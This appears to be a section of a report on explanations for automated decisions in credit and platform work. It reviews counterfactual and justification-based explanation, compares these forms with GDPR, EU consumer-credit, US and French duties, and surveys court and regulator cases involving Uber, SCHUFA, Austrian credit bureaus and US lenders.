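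### Three kinds of mistake

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Alice Huang and Thomas Grote ask the narrower question of whether counterfactuals give people grounds to demand that a decision be revoked. In their view, information is good enough if it shows a serious possibility of error that warrants a review, even if it doesn't prove the decision wrong. They then examine three ways a decision can be wrong.

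The first is discrimination. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a lawsuit over personality tests in hiring. A useful counterfactual for him would be "With a better test result, you would have got an interview." He would still have to show that his illness had lowered the result and that it was irrelevant to the job.

In an invented case, an employer's model rejects Kenji. It would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. A search program that treats the extra year as the smaller change would report only that change. The report would help him with his next application but leave out his best argument against the rejection. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if race was not the main reason for the decision. A list of principal reasons could therefore omit the counterfactual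 he needs.

This is why they expect no single counterfactual to serve both recourse and contestation. Recourse requires inputs that a person can change, while claims of discrimination usually concern characteristics she can't, such as race or age. Methods designed for recourse often exclude these inputs on purpose. Testing them all takes a lot of computation, because a model may treat someone differently only for a combination of characteristics. For example, it might reject a Black woman, a Black man and a white woman but accept a white man with the same qualifications. Three yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in seven combinations, and ten can be changed in 1,023.

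In the second case, the model is accurate in general but wrong about one person. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the link to fatigue is sensible, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave the body with too much iron. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the link doesn't apply to him.

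The third case is a mistake in the record. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its figures for her debts and income are wrong or out of date. A counterfactual reveals this only if it happens to mention one of those figures.

### When the record is wrong

The invented lender could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its applicant has spent six years in her job, but the lender recorded one. Her correct score is 40 + 30 − 10 = 60, so the lender should have approved her. A letter telling her that an income of 3,250 euros would have been enough would be true of the model but would hide the mistake. If the letter instead told her that six years in the job would have been enough, she would see at once that something was wrong.

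The choice between these two letters depends on the distance measure. Of the three measures compared earlier, only the one for group A, in which tenure varies widely, would have led the search program to report the six years. The program can't search for the mistake because it can't detect which input is wrong. Wachter and colleagues were therefore right that a counterfactual can direct someone to the data that mattered, but it may direct her to an item other than the mistaken one.

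An American notice would name length of employment under either of the CFPB's two comparisons. The notice need not say how long the lender thought she had worked there, so she might conclude that six years was too short. A list of the figures the lender used would expose the mistake immediately, and producing it requires no explanation software. Huang and Grote likewise recommend asking people directly whether the information on file is correct.

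### Letting people ask their own questions

For other kinds of mistake, Huang and Grote want to let people submit their own counterfactuals to the model, as Freiesleben and colleagues proposed. The applicant could enter her real figures and find that the model approves her. Kenji could change only his race to see whether the decision changes. This would make it harder for a company to choose the explanation that suits it best, and let people use knowledge about themselves that the company doesn't have.

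The company would have to limit the number of queries, because people could otherwise reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. With only a few queries, an applicant would have to decide whether to test her strongest suspicion first or spread the queries over different kinds of input. She may not even know what to suspect. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with headaches who can't tell which of her habits matters until a doctor asks the right questions. They suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge could help applicants, although this would cost money.

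Queries can also miss proxies. If a model uses postcode as a proxy for race but doesn't take race as an input, changing the applicant's race won't change the decision. Even so, the proposal suits contestation better than a single automatic counterfactual, because the person who needs the evidence chooses what to test. Huang and Grote present it as a practical suggestion, not the only acceptable procedure.

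### Explanation or justification

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) thinks that researchers have been trying to explain the wrong thing. He argues that technical explanations serve developers' needs, and that giving them to consumers creates a "regulatory fiction" in which a company formally complies but its customers learn nothing useful. In his studies with colleagues, lawyers were unsure what to make of explanations that highlighted the passages a model had relied on, and tax lawyers found such output unlike anything they normally work with.

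Górski's main argument rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to present the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects her to describe the brain activity behind her decision. If she relies on an expert, she can't simply write that the expert decided. Górski wants a bank that relies on a credit score to justify a refusal in the same way, including by citing the contract terms and legal rules that support it.

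Such a letter would be easier to contest than a list of weights. It would also answer the question of the consumer in Hesse, who wanted to know what his flat had to do with his finances. European law gives some support to the demand that lenders explain why the data they use is relevant. The Consumer Credit Directive allows lenders to assess people only on relevant and accurate financial information that is necessary and proportionate, and the EU's data protection guidelines recommend explaining why the categories of data are pertinent. Górski also reads the directive as displacing Article 86 of the AI Act in credit scoring. If he is right, SHAP's top ranking for Article 86 matters more to employers and public authorities than to consumer lenders.

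A good justification can be a false account of how a decision was made. Suppose the invented lender writes that the applicant's income would not cover the repayments on a second loan. This is a sensible ground for refusing credit, but the lender's formula does not use the repayments. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so the letter would not comply, however well argued. Górski discusses the SCHUFA judgment but not *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the court set this standard.

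The comparison with judges is also weaker than it looks. A higher court can overturn a judgment if its reasons are bad, but if an applicant refutes a reason that played no part in her score, the score stays the same and the lender can write another letter. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to support them. That would increase the risk of producing convincing reasons that had no influence on the decision.

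Górski's position, however, is less absolute than his title. He wants the right to explanation to include legal justification as well as technical explanation, but he would leave the exact workings of the model out of the letter. The judgment is compatible with this as long as the lender first accurately describes its procedure and then defends it.

### How each form of explanation compares with the law

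The table compares six forms of explanation with five legal duties. "Met" means the form could satisfy the duty by itself, and "partly" means it supplies only some of the required content. The ratings assume that all the explanations are plainly worded and that all except language models' own rationales are accurate. They are interpretations of the legal texts, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the combinations.

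A single counterfactual does not satisfy Regulation B because the easiest change may not be a principal reason for the decision. When the invented lender compares its applicant with all applicants, the principal reasons are her time in the job and her open loan, but the nearest counterfactual changes only her income. A log of fixed rules lists every step, but the lender must still pick out the main reasons. A language model's rationale meets none of the legal duties because the lender can't show that the stated reasons produced the decision.

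| Form of explanation | GDPR: procedure actually applied | Consumer Credit Directive: logic, risks and effects | Regulation B: principal reasons | French code: data, weights and operations | AI Act, Article 86: system's role and main elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | Partly | Partly | Unmet | Unmet | Partly |
| Counterfactuals covering every input that mattered | Met for simple models, if the court accepts this form | Partly | Partly | Unmet | Partly |
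| Feature attribution against a suitable reference applicant | Partly | Partly | Met | Partly | Partly |
| Log of fixed rules with a short summary | Met | Partly | Partly | Met, if it gives the sources of the data | Met, if the Act covers the system and the log records human involvement |
| Language model's own rationale | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |
| Legal justification without the calculation | Unmet | Partly | Unmet | Unmet | Partly |

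## What people receive in practice: disputes, regulators' findings and deployed systems

Courts and regulators have rarely got as far as comparing one form of explanation with another. In the European cases below, companies had typically sent a short notice or a general description of their system, and the dispute was over whether that was enough. American lenders routinely give reasons, so disputes in the US are more often about whether those reasons are true.

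### The Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and explained this only in general terms. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their involvement largely symbolic. It treated deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them.

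The other two cases concerned the everyday running of the platforms. The court ordered Uber to explain how its systems matched drivers with passengers and set fares, and Ola to explain how it used the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles it kept on drivers. It did not accept either company's argument that trade secrecy justified withholding the information.

The drivers had won information they could use in a challenge, but Uber did not supply all of it. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ordered the company to pay 584,000 euros in penalties for failing to comply with the ruling on deactivations.

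A driver who is told only that he committed "fraud" can do no more than deny it. He needs to know which trips looked suspicious and why, so that he can point to a closed road or a passenger who changed her destination. A counterfactual such as "You would have kept your account if you had not taken these detours" would hardly help him beyond identifying the detours.

### The 2026 fine on Uber

Uber's deactivations also led to a much larger regulatory case. In 2020 an association representing more than 170 drivers complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 it fined the company €824.99 million for conduct between 2018 and 2022.

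According to the regulators, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers flagged for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings. No human took part in these decisions, and blocked drivers could not earn money through the app.

The Dutch data protection authority's case against Uber was only partly about explanation. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, lists breaches of Article 22 of the GDPR, on automated decisions, and Article 13, on the information a company must give people when it collects their data. It does not list Article 15, under which people can ask about a decision already made. The regulator found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions, but the summary includes no finding on whether any driver received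 an adequate explanation of their own deactivation.

The published summary also doesn't divide the fine between the two breaches, as the marketing news site PPC Land points out in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). A 10 million euro fine from December 2023, which arose from the same complaint, dealt more directly with information. CNIL describes it as a penalty for failing to inform drivers.

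Uber has appealed against the new fine. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, saying it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number is relevant to the size of the fine, but not to the regulator's finding that no human made the decisions.

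The fine does not compensate the drivers. Sterling reports that a Swiss digital-rights group that helped them obtain their data is preparing a class action to seek compensation. Some drivers have now waited more than six years since they complained, and a court could still reduce or annul the fine. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40 percent of the 7.1 billion euros in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

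In April 2026 the Dutch authority also opened a consultation on draft guidance about what a good explanation should contain. The draft covers the boundary between general and specific explanations and how far trade secrets can limit what is explained.

### Austria after *Dun & Bradstreet*

The CJEU's February 2025 judgment on CK's phone contract sent her dispute back to the court in Vienna and had a mixed effect on other Austrian cases.

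Two weeks after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the credit bureaus' trade association. The authority said that a general description of a scoring procedure would probably no longer be enough and that explanations had to address the individual case. It also repeated the court's points on counterfactual information and trade secrets, and warned that bureaus that broke the rules could face a fine.

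In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to a complaint from 2018, as PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports. The credit bureau had answered the complainant's request with three pages that gave only general purposes for using the data, such as "providing credit information", and had denied making automated decisions. It emerged in court that the bureau had sent companies a score of 2.02 for this person in 2016 and 2018, along with a "traffic light" rating of 2, both of which indicated very good creditworthiness.

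The bureau had claimed trade secrecy without identifying the secrets or submitting them to the court for review, despite repeated requests. The court gave it four weeks to provide a proper explanation. By then the complainant had waited six and a half years to learn how the bureau had reached a favourable score, and someone with a bad score would have been applying for credit with it throughout that time.

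In April 2019 a mail-order company asked a credit bureau for a man's score. Two years later he asked the bureau for information about his data, and the data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the logic of its scoring. The Federal Administrative Court agreed in November 2025, finding that the company's system could automatically refuse to let customers pay by instalments or on invoice if their score was too low.

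In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), set that ruling aside. The lower court had found that a bad score could lead to a refusal, but had not established whether the company had made a particular decision about this man or how such a decision had affected him. The judges held that without those findings nobody could tell whether his score had largely determined a decision, and the right to an explanation under Article 15 depends on that.

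The ruling is easy to defend on the wording of the GDPR, since Article 22 is about decisions and a score that nobody acts on is not obviously one. But it puts a heavy burden on the person seeking an explanation. An online shop might check her score and withhold the option to pay by invoice without telling her about the check. She would then need information from the shop to show that there was a decision before she could ask the bureau to explain it. The CJEU had tried to close this kind of gap in its SCHUFA judgment.

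A dispute may continue even after a bureau improves its explanation. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 2025/12/17 Ro 2023/04/0029* (2025), an official headnote, describes a company that supplemented its explanation and argued there was nothing left to decide. The data protection authority replied that the supplemented version still did not fully meet the requirements. The court would not drop the case because it would first have had to decide how far the right to an explanation extends.

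Kellner and Legath (2025), in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, note a further request for a ruling on automated credit scoring under Article 22, so the CJEU may have to rule on the subject again.

### SCHUFA in the German courts

In late 2025, the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled in the case of OQ, the woman whose refused loan led to the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, she applied to TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros in July 2018. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96 percent, which put her in the category of "significantly increased to high risk". She had no record of missed payments and had met her mortgage commitments.

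SCHUFA had sent her several letters. They listed the types of data it generally used and referred to explanations on its website, but did not tell her which data had lowered her own score. The court found this insufficient. As PPC Land describes the ruling, SCHUFA must

- identify the categories of her data that it actually used, and say whether they included information about her neighbourhood;
- explain why those categories help to predict repayment;
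- rank the factors by their influence on her score;
- explain how changes in individual items would have altered the score;
- explain why 85.96 percent counted as a high risk.

This is the most detailed account in these cases of what a refused borrower should receive. It combines principal reasons with counterfactual information, which the CJEU had permitted but not required. The second item also requires a partial justification, because SCHUFA has to defend the relevance of the data as well as report that it used them. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), which summarises the court's press release, is less specific. It reports that SCHUFA owes an individualised account of the procedure it applied and that abstract information is not enough, but it doesn't mention a ranking or the effect of changes.

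SCHUFA may keep its formulas and its statistical comparison groups secret. OQ could therefore receive a ranking of factors without learning whom SCHUFA compared her with, even though the ranking can change with the choice of reference applicant.

The judgment required the data protection commissioner of Hesse to act against SCHUFA but let him choose the measures. It did not reverse the refusal, and it allowed appeals. More than seven years after her application, OQ had established what SCHUFA should have told her, but by then this was of little use for getting the loan.

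She also had evidence that most people lack. TeamBank had confirmed to the data protection authority that it requested a SCHUFA score for every application, and SCHUFA had built a special model for the bank's product. The judges concluded that such a score necessarily carried substantial weight, even though the bank also considered other factors.

German civil courts have disagreed about how much a claimant must prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes several first-instance rulings against SCHUFA, including one that awarded a claimant 3,000 euros for multiple violations. In 2024 the regional court in Leipzig considered it enough that a score might determine a third party's decision. The higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich have required specific proof that the score determined the decision in the claimant's case. OLG München's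 *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) applied this requirement to a claimant who asked the court to prohibit automated scoring.

The strict approach resembles the Austrian one and creates the same difficulty for people whose bank or landlord won't say why it turned them down. SCHUFA has announced appeals against the rulings it lost, so higher courts may overturn the lenient approach.

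Some claimants who could show serious consequences have won damages. A court in Bremen awarded 1,000 euros to a man who had been unable to rent a home or get insurance because of his credit score, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*. Damages may deter a credit bureau from withholding an explanation, but a claimant who wins them may still not know which entry to correct.

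### SCHUFA's published points table

While these cases were going on, SCHUFA replaced its main scoring system with one that consumers can read. The old system had six industry-specific scores, calculated from more than 250 criteria, according to conference slides by Blasek (2025). SCHUFA announced the new score in April 2025 and launched it in March 2026. It uses twelve criteria, and consumers can see the points for each and add them up.

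Several criteria measure length of time, such as the age of a person's oldest bank contract, oldest credit card and current address. Others cover recent activity, including new instalment loans, card inquiries and inquiries from outside banking. The table also includes payment defaults, mortgages, the longest remaining term of any instalment loan and whether the person's identity has been verified.

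This interpretable model is used nationwide and makes most post-hoc explanation of the score unnecessary. A consumer can work out her own counterfactuals. Suppose she made card inquiries on 10 May, 20 June and 30 July 2026. With three inquiries in twelve months, she gets the minimum for that criterion. If she makes no more, she can expect the full 117 points once the last inquiry is over a year old, in August 2027. Under the old system she would have had to ask SCHUFA, and OQ's experience suggests that SCHUFA would not have given her a date.

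The announcement also weakened SCHUFA's position in court. The Wiesbaden judges found no plausible reason for withholding an explanation from OQ when the company had already promised full transparency for its future score. PwC Legal presents the reform as a response to concerns about transparency and data protection that the CJEU's two judgments had intensified.

The table explains a refusal only if the lender used the score it describes, and many lenders still use other SCHUFA scores. OQ's refusal would be hard to explain with the new table, because TeamBank used a score designed for one of its own products. The table also doesn't show a lender's threshold, so a consumer with 620 points can't tell whether 640 would have been enough.

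A readable table also doesn't settle disputes about the data or the criteria. The man in Lower Saxony could see that his disputed address record mattered, and the consumer in Hesse could see that his housing mattered, but SCHUFA still decides what evidence to accept and which criteria to use.

### True and false reasons in the United States

American lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal, so applicants usually receive some explanation of their own case, but they cannot easily tell whether it is correct.

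In January 2025 the CFPB published findings from its examinations of lenders that used complex scoring models for credit cards, some of them built with machine learning. Examiners found that lenders had not done enough to ensure that their methods identified the right reasons for a refusal, and told them to test and validate those methods. The bureau did not name the lenders or say how many notices were inaccurate. The weakness could affect many people, because the tools that Blattner and colleagues tested often disagreed about the same applicant.

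In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general. The attorney general mainly alleged discrimination by Earnest's underwriting models, but also alleged that its refusal notices did not give applicants accurate reasons.

In the clearest case of false reasons, people rather than software made them up. In 2023 the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million, of which $1.4 million went to the people affected. The bureau found that between 2015 and 2021 employees had singled out credit card applicants whose surnames suggested Armenian descent, treated them more harshly and invented other reasons for refusing them. An applicant would have learned nothing about the discrimination from her letter, and might have tried to fix a problem that had not caused the refusal. Investigators could uncover the discrimination because they had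 access to the bank's records and staff. A false reason from a model would probably be harder to spot, since no employee needs to know that it is false.

In 2019 several Apple Card customers complained that the issuing bank, Goldman Sachs, had given husbands much higher credit limits than their wives, although the couples shared their finances. New York's financial regulator analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The bank could state the factors behind its decision on everyone who had complained to the regulator, but the customers had not received a convincing account of those factors at the time, which let suspicion of discrimination spread.

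Apple introduced a programme that gave some refused applicants monthly steps towards approval, such as paying down debts. This commercial form of recourse is more helpful than a bare list of reasons to someone who wants the card, but it does not help someone who thinks the refusal was a mistake.

### Cases that never reach a court

Litigated cases are a small and unusual sample. SCHUFA handles about 320,000 inquiries a day, according to PPC Land's report on the Wiesbaden judgment, but only a few people have taken their disputes as far as OQ did. Someone who receives a clear letter, or gets an error corrected with one phone call, has no reason to sue. The cases therefore can't show what share of explanations is inadequate, and they probably make the average explanation look worse than it is.

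They also leave out people with serious problems. To complain, a person must know that an automated system was involved and that she has rights. PPC Land's report on the Uber fine mentions a survey by the Dutch regulator in which nearly two in five residents did not know that they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. A human rights organisation and a digital-rights group supported the Uber drivers, and CK and OQ each persisted for years. A refused applicant without such help or patience does not appear in the record, even if her explanation was very bad.

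The disputes also cluster in a few fields. *A Legal and Technical Assessment of the Rights to Information* (Bringas Colmenarejo, 2025), a doctoral thesis, reviews European cases on automated decisions and groups them under workplace management, credit scoring, and facial recognition and crowd control. In the first two, people usually notice the harm at once because they lose work or can't get a loan. But a job applicant filtered out by a program may never find out that there was anything to contest.

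Regulators see some systems that never lead to a complaint. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees many of the largest technology companies, describes its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025 in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily, and the regulator aims to find risks before a product reaches the European market. Supervision at that stage can improve the design of an explanation, but it happens before anyone has received one. The report has about one page on automated decisions and about four on transparency in general.

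To find out what people usually receive, a regulator would have to take a random sample of refusal letters from lenders' files and compare them with the data and models behind the decisions. American bank examiners already have access to such files, but their published findings cover the problems they found, not how often the letters were right.
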